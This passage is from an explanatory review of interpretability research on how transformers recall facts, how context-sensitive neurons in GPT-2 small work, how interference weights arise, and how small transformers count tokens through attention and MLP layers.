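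The MLP then changes the balance between the heads. Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of what the heads in the same layer wrote, plus a multiple of the earlier residual stream and a constant vector:

MLP output ≈ constant + Σₕ wₕ · (output of head h) + w · (earlier residual stream)

The MLP adds more of what the head wrote when the weight is positive and removes some when it is negative. In layer 9, head 8 had the highest weight, 0.08. Only two other weights were positive, and head 11 had the lowest, −0.64.

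The word "amplification" is slightly misleading here. The residual stream already contains each head's output once, so after the MLP it contains 1.08 times the output of head 8 and 0.36 times that of head 11. Head 8 stands out mainly because the MLP suppresses most of the others. The result also describes a whole layer, and many different sets of neurons could produce the same weights.

In layer 10, the constant vector moves the prediction away from the country and towards the capital. But it is the same for every prompt, so it can only favour capitals in general. Information about the right capital must come from elsewhere, likely from head 8 in layer 9. When Lv and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs with their approximation, the average logit of the right capital changed by only 0.07. This result is less impressive because every prompt asked for a capital, and a constant can capture whatever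 the prompts have in common.

They also found that the attention sink affects the model's predictions. In the last layer, most heads attend to the first token and copy common words such as "and" from it, which makes the correct answer less likely. Blocking this attention and subtracting the last MLP's constant vector raised the probability of the right capital from 5.5% to 25.9%.

### Whether other models do the same

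In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored the original output of one module at a time. At the subject's last token, early MLPs had the largest effect in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do.

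Their other tests don't agree so clearly. In one, they restored the whole vector at the subject but kept either an attention layer or an MLP layer in its corrupted state. For each model, they chose the layers where the effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
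| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLP matters far more than attention in every model. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention because information can take another route around a single blocked layer. They therefore removed the output of five neighbouring layers at once and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. In the Qwen models, removing early attention also caused a substantial drop. In their fuller results, they describe Qwen models as using both attention and MLPs, which seems safer than concluding that attention matters more.

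Even a large effect from attention wouldn't show that attention stores the facts. In Pythia, the MLPs did the lookup, but removing attention in layer 0 or 1 still ruined recall because information about the first name no longer reached the surname. The same could explain the Qwen results. One could test this by freezing Qwen's early attention patterns at their averages, as in Pythia, and checking whether the MLPs still recover the fact from the sum of the tokens.

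Choe and colleagues couldn't explain why the families differ. A DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama, so the cause probably lies in the original model rather than in DeepSeek's additional training.

### Returning to the neurons in 2026

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, returned to the problem that had stopped the Pythia team. They cite the 2023 study as one reason researchers gave up on neurons. They found that recall usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

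They reached this result by examining what each neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare a neuron's output vector to a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model to change its behaviour. Unlike with a steering vector, the context determines when the neuron adds its output. A neuron can fire on many unrelated texts and still write something simple. In the cases they sampled, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

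This changes part of the 2023 conclusion, in which Nanda and colleagues expected to find little of interest between the name and the answer. If the neurons involved in a fact each write a related concept, a person can read the intermediate steps, even if there are many. That would also help explain the test with nine facts about Michael Jordan. Neurons that write about Chicago, films or years would matter for different facts, and the only two facts with a moderate correlation both had a year as their answer.

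The 2023 team, however, was trying to answer the harder question of how the weights turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into a vector that means basketball. Knowing what a neuron writes doesn't answer this. The team knew that the baseball neuron promotes baseball but couldn't fully explain what makes it fire for the right names. Nanda and colleagues made a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which might find a feature for Michael Jordan but wouldn't show how the MLPs compute it.

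Better descriptions of when neurons fire don't explain how the model stores each athlete's sport either. Tigges and colleagues can often predict a neuron's strong activations from a short description, but "fires on the names of baseball players" only restates the lookup table. Predicting the activation from this description requires knowing who plays baseball, which is the knowledge whose storage the Pythia team wanted to explain.

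Researchers also disagree about how far the newer results extend. Cammarata argues that superposition, the idea behind the Pythia study, was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known image model. Improvements to the architecture made nearly all the neurons in the last layer of such a model easy to interpret, without any change in its size or training data. If the same were true of language models, some of the difficulty in Pythia might come from its design. Even so, a readable set of neurons can still be too large for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needs on each token to keep its loss within 2.9% of the original. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, 21.5% compared with 37.9%, but about twenty times as many in total.

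The 2026 work therefore answers the objection that neurons involved in recall are meaningless, at least for the models studied, but it does not explain the lookup itself. Those models include Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than Pythia-2.8b and has gated neurons. Pythia's layers 2 to 6 would be a good place to combine the two approaches, because the input there is known to be close to a sum of two name vectors. Researchers could read what each neuron writes and use the non-linear excess to find which neurons first combine the names.

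## Neurons that respond to the surrounding text in GPT-2 small

Gibson found neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to properties of the surrounding text, such as its topic or whether its spelling is British or American. These neurons are in the first layer, where researchers can work out much more of a neuron's input from the weights than they can for the neurons that promote a sport in Pythia, which come several layers after the athlete's name.

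Researchers usually find such neurons by running a model on a large collection of texts and seeing what activates each neuron. Gibson instead used the weights and a single sample text to calculate what should activate them. All the experiments together took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

### Splitting an attention weight into position and token

In GPT-2's first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. Without layer normalization, each key and each attention score would also be the sum of a token part and a position part. Exponentiating a sum gives a product, so each exponentiated score in the softmax would be a token factor times a position factor.

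LayerNorm complicates this because it divides the vector by a length that depends on both parts. Gibson therefore approximates the length separately for each part. For the token part, he uses the length the vector would have if the token were at the current position, n. For the position part, he uses a typical length, regardless of the token. This works because the position vectors are nearly at right angles to the token embeddings and change length slowly from one position to the next.

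Using a typical length is the less accurate of the two approximations, because the true length at a given position varies by about 20% in either direction between tokens. To limit the error, Gibson moves the position vector of n from the position part to the token part. The position part is then zero at n and small nearby, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention.

The attention weight on position i becomes

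aᵢ ≈ pᵢ · tᵢ / D, with D = Σⱼ pⱼ · tⱼ

Here pᵢ is the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern it would have if every token were the same. The token factor tᵢ measures how strongly the head weights the token at i, regardless of its position. The denominator D is the kernel-weighted average of the token factors. The current token affects all three because it supplies the query.

Gibson compared the approximate patterns of six heads with the true ones on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The approximation typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

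As in any softmax, the denominator affects the absolute weights of two tokens but not their relative weight.

### Why some denominators barely change

The heads in GPT-2 small's first layer have three types of positional kernel. Some favour the most recent tokens, some cover the whole text about equally, and some decay slowly with distance. A kernel's shape depends only weakly on the current token, and the kernel mostly moves with the current position.

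A broad kernel makes the denominator more stable because no single token counts for much. Suppose the denominator is 1, and we replace one earlier token with another whose token factor is 2 instead of 0.5:

| | Broad head | Local head |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel value at the replaced token | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| New denominator | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| Drop in every other token's attention weight | 3% | 38% |

For a whole text, Gibson treats the earlier tokens as independent draws from a fixed distribution. The variance of the denominator is then

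Var(D) = Var(t) · Σⱼ pⱼ²

where the sum covers the positions before n. If the kernel gives equal weight to k positions, the sum of squares is 1/k. With token factors that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator's standard deviation is about 0.07 for 50 positions and 0.29 for three. The formula also shows why weak dependence on content helps. If a head treats all tokens nearly alike, Var(t) is small, and D stays close to its mean whatever the text contains.

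Words in real text are not drawn independently, so Gibson also measured the denominators. When the current token was "the", they stayed moderately stable throughout each text. At the middle of the context window, they also clustered around a common value across 1,000 web texts, more tightly for some heads than others.

If D is nearly constant, we can replace it with a fixed number. The absolute weight of a token then depends only on that token, the current token and their positions, so we can predict it without knowing the rest of the text.

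### Where the prediction fails

The denominators of heads 0, 6 and 8 vary the most. These heads give extra or reduced attention to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), so their denominators depend on how many stop words a text contains. Programming text has an unusual number of stop words, and its denominators in heads 6 and 8 are outliers. A Java file was also an outlier in head 2.

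A denominator can still be stable within a program, but around a different value than in prose. If it is 0.8 where the prediction assumes 1, every attention weight in that head is 25% larger than predicted, though the ratios between the weights are still right. But when several heads have errors of different sizes, their combined output can also have the wrong proportions, because a token may affect a neuron mainly through one head.

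Gibson suggests taking the denominators from a programming text when studying code, or sorting texts into groups with similar denominators. Both approaches require knowing something about the text as well as the weights. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a blog version of the paper, concludes that one can't work out these circuits from the weights alone.

### Combining six heads into one sum

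Six of the first-layer heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have slowly decaying kernels of similar shape. Gibson simplifies their part of the pre-activation formula in four steps:

1. Replace the true attention weights with the approximate ones.
2. Treat the LayerNorm scale as a function of the current token and position only, and calculate each token contribution as if the token stood at the current position.
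3. Replace the six positional kernels with one median kernel.
4. Take the six denominators from a "calibration text" with an average number of stop words.

The error from the first step has an upper limit. If a neuron's token contributions through one head range from −3 to 3 after division by the scale, moving 5% of the attention can change the neuron's input by at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. The error is usually smaller, because it reaches this limit only when the attention moves from one extreme token to the opposite extreme.

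After all four steps, the six heads together add approximately

Σᵢ pᵢ · C(xᵢ), with C(x) = Σₕ tₕ(x) · cₕ(x) / (s · Dₕ)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, cₕ(x) is the contribution of token x through head h, and s is the LayerNorm scale. Call C(x) the combined contribution of x. For each neuron, it is a single number per token in the vocabulary, and it includes both how much attention the six heads give the token and what they copy from it.

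Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. It treats the text as a "bag of words", in which the order of the words matters only through their distance from the current position. The blog version compares the sum to a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how strongly it suggests one category over another, then adds up the scores.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, 2024) describes attention heads that detect contexts where a particular token is likely to come next and activate a neuron that predicts that token. Gibson's six heads are more general, since their summary of the text feeds many neurons that respond to different subjects.

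### A neuron for British and American English

Neuron 704 shows how this works. These are some of the tokens with the highest and lowest combined contributions:

| | Raise the pre-activation | Lower the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | favour, centre, behaviour, defence, programme | favor, center, behavior, defense, program |
| Places | London, Australia, Scotland, Sydney | Texas, Seattle, Oregon, Iowa |
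| Other words | whilst, keen, BBC, NHS | mom, gotten, folks, attorney |

For more than a dozen words, the Commonwealth spelling is among the 50 highest tokens and the American spelling is among the 50 lowest. This would be very unlikely if the neuron were unrelated to the difference in spelling.

Some of the highest tokens are pieces of words, such as "recogn", "emphas" and "analys". GPT-2's tokenizer probably splits "recognise" but has a single token for "recognize", and that token is among the lowest. The piece "recogn" would then indicate British spelling before the ending appears.

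An example with invented numbers shows how the neuron adds up this evidence. Suppose each Commonwealth token has a combined contribution of 5, each American token −5, and every other token 0. Suppose also that the kernel value is 0.02 at every relevant position, and that everything else, including the bias, adds −0.25 to the pre-activation.

| Relevant tokens in the text | From the six heads | Pre-activation |
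|---|---|---|
| favour | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| favour, centre, programme, behaviour | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| favour, center, program, behavior | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| favor, center, program, behavior | −0.4 | −0.65 |

One British spelling isn't enough to activate the neuron, but four are. In the third text, the three American spellings outweigh "favour". Changing "favour" to "favor" lowers the pre-activation by 0.2, because it removes positive evidence and adds negative evidence.

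This neuron would also be sensitive to the denominators. If all six doubled, the four British spellings would add only 0.2 and the pre-activation would fall to −0.05, so the neuron would be inactive even though the ratios between the attention weights hadn't changed. It therefore depends on the absolute attention weights, but in ordinary prose the denominators are stable, which keeps those weights roughly in the range where the neuron works.

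Neuron 704 was inactive on the calibration text, which supplied only the six denominators. Gibson therefore found the neuron's preference for Commonwealth English from the weights rather than from examples that activate it.

### How Gibson selected the neurons

Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and the position as 512, the middle of GPT-2's context window. For each of the 3,072 first-layer neurons, Gibson then ranked all tokens by the absolute value of each token's combined contribution, and counted the neuron as context-sensitive if the 20th largest value exceeded 5.0.

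The blog version used only the largest contribution. Using the 20th largest is stricter, because one odd token can no longer qualify a neuron. Gibson set the threshold to select at least 100 neurons, about 3% of the layer, so the count doesn't measure how common such neurons are. The selected neurons may belong to the context-dependent minority that could be missed in Knittel and Pfister's averages.

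Gibson then gave the 50 highest tokens for each neuron to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and asked it to name the topic. Many of the results are convincing. Neuron 508 has tokens such as "Jupiter", "telescope" and "galaxies", and neuron 899 has "quarterback" and "linebacker". Others are less convincing. For example, DeepSeek-R1 labelled neuron 1382 as responding to medical symptoms, although the neuron's list begins with "bling", "showing", "suggests" and "famous".

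The published list also makes the neurons look tidier than they are. Gibson told DeepSeek-R1 to leave out neurons dominated by "glitch tokens", which don't resemble ordinary words, and left out neurons with offensive associations. Even a good label only summarizes the highest tokens, and doesn't show that the neuron helps the model predict text on that topic.

### How well the approximation works

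To test the approximation, Gibson ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 random web texts, replacing only the current token in each with "the". This gave the true amount that the six heads added to each selected neuron's pre-activation. The median correlation between the true and predicted amounts was 0.95, and the prediction left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained.

With a correlation of 0.95, a straight-line correction of the predictions would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained, so some of the error is a consistent bias. Gibson noticed a small bias for some neurons and couldn't explain it, but the denominators are the likely cause in one case. Neuron 1710 responds to religious texts, and the approximation consistently underestimated its input when the text was the Bible, which has an unusual number of stop words.

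The test supports only the claim that a weighted sum over the preceding tokens describes most of what these six heads contribute to a neuron's input. The figures don't measure how well one can predict the neuron's full activation, because they leave out the own-token term, the bias, the other six heads and the GELU. They also apply only when the current token is "the", because a different current token changes the query, which changes the positional kernels, token factors and denominators.

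Gibson's method depends on how GPT-2 represents position. It is even easier to apply to models that add a number for distance directly to the attention score, because the positional part then never passes through LayerNorm. Many newer models use rotary embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With RoPE, a head could favour one token over another at some distances and the reverse at others, so a token would have no single factor. Gibson briefly examined Pythia, which uses RoPE, and couldn't rule this out.

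### Large weights that don't help the model

A large entry in any lookup table, including a list like the one for neuron 704, may be an accident of how the model stores information.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) deliberately produced such accidental connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Their network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, so even unrelated features had nonzero connections, which they call interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were large again, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network. In a more complex version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated them.

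In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic measured interference in a real but tiny language model. The model has one attention layer with four heads, an MLP with 1,024 ReLU neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so multiplying the matrices along a path gives that path a fixed weight.

They calculated such weights between four kinds of unit: tokens, positions, features and output logits. The features come from a transcoder, not from the model's own neurons. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP's output with 4,096 units, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the weights measure what a source token adds to a feature through one attention head. These are the same as this report's token contributions, but for a feature instead of a neuron.

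Writing out every connection turns 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights. For each weight, Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness, or how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, the average increase in prediction loss when they removed the weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the model predicts better without it.

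One of the researchers' examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It rarely matters because other paths outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

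### How many weights matter

About 95% of the 331 million weights had some effect on the output, but for most of them it was tiny. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured how much the loss rose from its original value of about 3.4:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did considerably more damage, so size is a poor guide to which weights the model can do without.

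In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so raised it. Many of these effects, in both directions, were too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the helpful weights lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it, and the weights with the largest effects were almost all helpful.

Turner and colleagues also estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model had parameters, so even a perfect filter for interference would leave far too many for a person to read. They suspect that the model would look simpler with better units than single tokens and their transcoder's features.

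### What the weights can hide about attention

Weights can mislead even when they aren't interference. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, even though its largest positive weights, which come from positions in the text, suggest that it detects a token's position. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, but these two effects nearly cancel. Together they never supply more than about 30% of what the feature needs to activate.

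The feature depends mainly on what attention brings from earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". The current token also contributes a term of its own, which is slightly positive for the line break but strongly negative for spaces and other blank tokens. All of these tokens receive similar input from attention, but the feature needs much more of it to activate on a space than on a line break. Turner and colleagues could see this only by running the model on text and measuring which inputs mattered.

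Their percentages don't carry over to neuron 704, which is in a different model and is a neuron rather than a learned feature. Interference also wouldn't make Gibson's predictions wrong, because an unrelated token with a large combined contribution does change the neuron's input when it appears. But describing the neuron from a list of such tokens could mislead, because some of them may never appear in a text where the neuron's output matters. The paired spellings make this problem unlikely for neuron 704 as a whole, but it is more likely for a single odd entry such as "accomplish", the 50th on its American list.

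## Counting tokens in small transformers

In factual recall, attention delivers the tokens that identify a fact, and the model's weights already store the answer. A count depends on the whole sequence, so the model has to compute it from the text, and the amount of attention a token receives can itself be the answer. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurs in a sequence. They found two solutions, which split the computation differently between attention and the MLP.

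### The task and the models

For the sequence A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Most experiments used sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. The researchers sampled the sequences so that high counts were about as common as low ones, and generated new sequences throughout training.

The model has one attention head and an MLP with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which outputs a logit for each possible count. Every position can attend to the whole sequence, including later tokens. The model has no position vectors, since order doesn't affect the count. It also has no normalization, so the scale in the pre-activation formula is 1. The head copies embeddings unchanged and adds them to the embedding of the current token.

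Behrens and colleagues compared three ways of mixing the tokens:

- **Fixed mixing:** the model learns how much each position takes from every other, but these amounts are the same for every sequence.
- **Dot-product attention:** the scores depend on the tokens, as in an ordinary head.
- **Dot-product attention with a beginning token:** every sequence starts with an extra token that the model doesn't have to count.

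Each version was trained with and without a softmax. Without the softmax, the head multiplies each embedding by its raw score, and the scores don't have to sum to 1.

### Relation-based counting

Suppose the 32 token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which requires each embedding to have at least 32 entries. The dot product of two embeddings is then 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. In a simplified version of Behrens and colleagues' construction, the head uses these dot products as its scores, without a softmax. If the current token occurs k times, the head outputs k times that token's embedding.

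One neuron is enough to read this. Its input weights are the sum of all 32 embeddings, so every token contributes 1 per unit of attention. The residual path supplies another 1 from the current token, and a bias of −1 removes it:

z = 1 + k − 1 = k

The neuron doesn't need information about which token is being counted, because attention has already compared the tokens. The output layer can convert the number z into a choice of count using the same logits as the selector construction for random facts, 2cz − c² for count c. The ReLU has no effect here because the pre-activation is always positive.

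Trained models with dot-product attention and no softmax came close to 100% accuracy with a single neuron if the embeddings had at least 32 entries.

### Inventory-based counting

Fixed mixing can't compare tokens, so the MLP has to do it. The construction gives every position the same weight, 1/L for a sequence of length L. The head's output is then the same everywhere and contains each token in proportion to its frequency. The MLP has one neuron for each token in the alphabet. The neuron for token t has the embedding of t as its input weights and a bias of −1, so its pre-activation is

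z = (number of t's) / L + (1 if t is the current token, otherwise 0) − 1

In the sequence A B D D B B, this gives:

| Neuron | At a D | At a B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The neurons for all other tokens are at −1. Only the current token's neuron fires, and the strength of its activation gives the count. The residual path determines which neuron fires, and attention determines how strongly it fires.

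This solution needs the ReLU because, without it, each logit would be the sum of a number for the current token and a number for the contents of the sequence. Such a sum can't separate the frequent tokens (B in BBBD, D in BDDD) from the rare ones (D in BBBD, B in BDDD), for the same reason it failed on the basketball players' names.

A trained model with fixed mixing, a softmax, 64 entries and 64 neurons reached 100% accuracy. Its attention was close to uniform, with a weight of about 0.16 on the current position and 0.09 on each of the others.

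The neuron receives a token's frequency rather than its count. Two occurrences in 10 tokens add 0.2 to its pre-activation, but two in 20 tokens add only 0.1. An MLP that has learned to convert these values to counts at one sequence length would therefore give wrong counts at another.

Relation-based counting uses fewer neurons, but not necessarily fewer parameters. With embeddings of 32 entries, the MLP has 53 parameters if it has one neuron and 1,386 if it has 32. But the query and key matrices have 2,048 parameters, while fixed mixing has only 100.

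### When the softmax hides the count

In the experiments, dot-product attention worked less well with a softmax than without one. With a softmax, it approached 100% accuracy only when the model had at least about as many neurons and embedding entries as there were tokens in the alphabet. With 32 of each, one model reached 99.47%.

In the sequence A B D D B B, D occurs twice and B three times. If attention scores are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the softmax at a D gives each of the two D's a weight of 0.29 and each of the other four tokens 0.11. At a B, it gives each of the three B's 0.24 and each of the other three tokens 0.09.

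If every token contributes 1 to a neuron, that neuron now receives exactly 1 from attention in both cases, because the weights always sum to 1, so its input no longer depends on the count. A neuron that responds only to the current token still receives different amounts, 0.58 for D and 0.73 for B. The model can therefore use inventory-based counting, but it needs a separate neuron for each token.

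A beginning token makes a single neuron sufficient again. Suppose it has a score of 1 with every token and is the only token that contributes to the neuron. If the current token occurs k times, the beginning token's weight is

a = e / ((k + 1)e + L − k)

which is 0.22 for D and 0.20 for B. More copies of the current token leave less attention for the beginning token. The neuron's pre-activation falls as the count rises, and the output layer can assign each value to the right count.

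The table shows what attention adds to each kind of neuron. In the last two columns, all the scores are ten times as large, so the softmax gives almost no weight to tokens that don't match.

| Attention | Tokens that contribute to the neuron | D (2) | B (3) | D, scores × 10 | B, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax | All | 2 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Softmax | All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax | Current token only | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
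| Softmax, beginning token | Beginning token only | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If attention is very sharp and there is no beginning token, even a separate neuron for each token doesn't help the model count. The head's output is the average of identical embeddings, which is the same for two copies as for three. Inventory-based counting with a softmax works only if some attention goes to tokens that don't match. With a beginning token, sharper attention makes the outputs for different counts differ more, and the weight on the beginning token approaches 1/(k + 1) for k copies, whatever the length of the sequence.

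In this construction, the beginning token gets exactly as much attention as each copy of the current token, however many copies there are, so only the absolute attention weight indicates the count. The beginning token resembles a sink, but unlike the empty sinks discussed earlier, it must contribute to the neuron.

Behrens and colleagues' constructions show that a single head can do this task without a beginning token, as long as the model has no softmax or has enough neurons. Work with RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute, had suggested that the head needs that token.

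### What the trained models did

The best model with a softmax, a beginning token and only two neurons reached 99.9% accuracy, with 45-dimensional embeddings. Its attention weight on the beginning token varied with the count, as in the construction. But the head gave copies of the current token less attention than it gave other tokens, while the construction gives them more. If the beginning token's score stays about the same, its weight rises with the count instead of falling. Either direction works because the output layer only has to distinguish the values.

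To find out what the MLP used to predict the count, the researchers skipped the attention layer and fed the MLP artificial mixtures of embeddings. The predicted count changed when they varied the amount of the beginning token. Changing which other tokens were in the mixture had little effect.

The researchers also tested two softmax models without a beginning token, one with fixed mixing and one with dot-product attention. They mixed B, C and D in different proportions and added one of the three again, as the residual path would. The prediction depended mainly on the proportion of the added token, as expected for inventory-based counting. These tests treat the MLP as a whole, and the trained neurons may be less tidy than the constructed ones. In some models with fixed mixing, the count seemed to be spread over several neurons.

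When a model has the capacity for both solutions, it is harder to tell which one it uses. Behrens and colleagues examined how many independent directions the neurons' input weights covered. Models limited to inventory-based counting had 32 strong directions, one per token, and weaker ones beyond that. In models that could also use relation-based counting, one direction was often much stronger than the rest, but strength still dropped a little after the 32nd. These models may combine the two solutions. For dot-product attention without a softmax or a beginning token, the best accuracy fell from 100% to 99% once the MLP had enough neurons for an inventory.

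### Counting with smaller embeddings

With fewer than 32 entries, the embeddings can't all be at right angles, so tokens that don't match also add to the count. Suppose that a token occurs once among nine others, and that its embedding has a dot product of 0.1 with each of theirs. The three solutions without a softmax then behave as follows:

| Solution | What each other token adds | Apparent count |
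|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing, one neuron per token | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Dot-product attention, one shared neuron | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Dot-product attention, one neuron per token | 0.01 | 1.09 |

In the last row, the overlap counts twice because the head gives the other token a score of 0.1 and the neuron then responds to a tenth of what the head copied. The error is small enough to ignore because the answer must be a whole number.

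For sequences of 10 tokens, Behrens and colleagues' first construction tolerates overlaps between embeddings below 1/17, so 32 embeddings need at least 29 entries each. The second needs at least 30 entries. The third tolerates overlaps up to about 1/3, and the researchers wrote down a working version with 12. A larger MLP can therefore make up for smaller embeddings, even when attention already compares the tokens.

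A softmax reduces the errors further, because sharp attention gives almost no weight to tokens whose embeddings overlap only partly with the current one. The number of embedding entries then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the alphabet size. Behrens and colleagues estimate that 32 tokens require 7 entries, close to the smallest models that learned the task. With a beginning token, one neuron is enough at this size, so relation-based counting also saves many parameters. Without a beginning token, sharp attention leaves only very small differences between counts for the MLP to detect.

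In principle, 4 entries are enough with a beginning token, but this requires extremely precise calculations, and training never produced such a solution. Training probably also limited accuracy on sequences of 30 tokens, which fell well below what the constructions allow. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, models with fewer than 32 entries did worse, especially those with a softmax and a beginning token, so learning suitable embeddings is part of the solution. Adding a second layer helped slightly but didn't change the overall pattern.

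### Changing the type of MLP

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, repeated the task with 10 tokens, an alphabet of 32, and four attention heads. They tried an ordinary MLP, gated neurons, and a mixture of four small MLPs, or experts, with each token sent to only one. All versions had about the same total number of parameters.

Attention did more of the counting when the MLP had experts. A measure of the count signal in attention rose from 0.572 with an ordinary MLP to 0.722 with experts. But removing the MLP's output reduced accuracy to near chance in every version. When the task was instead to add 7 to a three-digit number, the model with experts still got 44% of the digits right without its MLP, compared with 12% for the ordinary model.

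Smithline and Mascioli conclude that attention and the MLP do complementary work in counting and can't replace each other. The near-chance accuracy isn't enough to determine which solution the models used, though. Even in relation-based counting, where attention makes every comparison, the output layer needs the count in the form that the MLP produces.

### From token frequencies to predictions

Counting also matters for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how attention supplies the necessary statistics to the MLPs of a two-layer transformer. (Cole Gibson is not the Gibson who studied GPT-2 small.)

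The researchers generated each sequence with a Markov chain, which chooses the next of 10 possible states with probabilities that depend only on the current one. They drew a fixed set of chains before training, and the model had to predict the next state without being told which chain had generated the sequence.

Early in training, the first attention layer spreads its weights almost evenly over the sequence. Its output represents how often each state has occurred, and the first MLP turns these frequencies into a prediction. The layer mixes tokens in the same way as in inventory-based counting, but the current state has almost no effect on the result. The fixed sum of the attention weights is not a problem here because the prediction requires only frequencies, not counts.

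Gibson and colleagues traced this path by replacing the vector passed along one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed. The important connections were those from the first attention layer to the first MLP and from that MLP to the output.

With more than about 94 training chains, the model next forms an induction head, which here averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. If there are fewer chains, it memorizes them instead. It first uses the same overall frequencies to recognize the chain, and the two MLPs combine those frequencies with the current state to retrieve the memorized probabilities.

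Later, the memorizing model also uses pairs of neighbouring states, which identify the chain more reliably. The first attention layer now copies the previous state to the current position, and the first MLP turns each pair into a new vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to make the prediction.

The first MLP has to come before the averaging. Without it, each pair would be represented by the sum of a vector for its first state and a vector for its second. The pairs AB and BA would then have the same average as AA and BB, even though they are evidence for different chains. A nonlinear MLP can give each pair a vector that isn't such a sum, so the average preserves information about which states occurred together.

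The researchers tested the last step with activation patching, replacing the second attention layer's output with its output on a sequence that another chain had generated. The model then used the other chain's probabilities to predict from the current state of its original sequence. Replacing the first attention layer's output had a similar effect in models that relied on overall frequencies. In both cases, changing only the statistics that attention collected changed which memorized chain the MLPs used. The researchers traced this effect to whole MLP layers, not to individual neurons.
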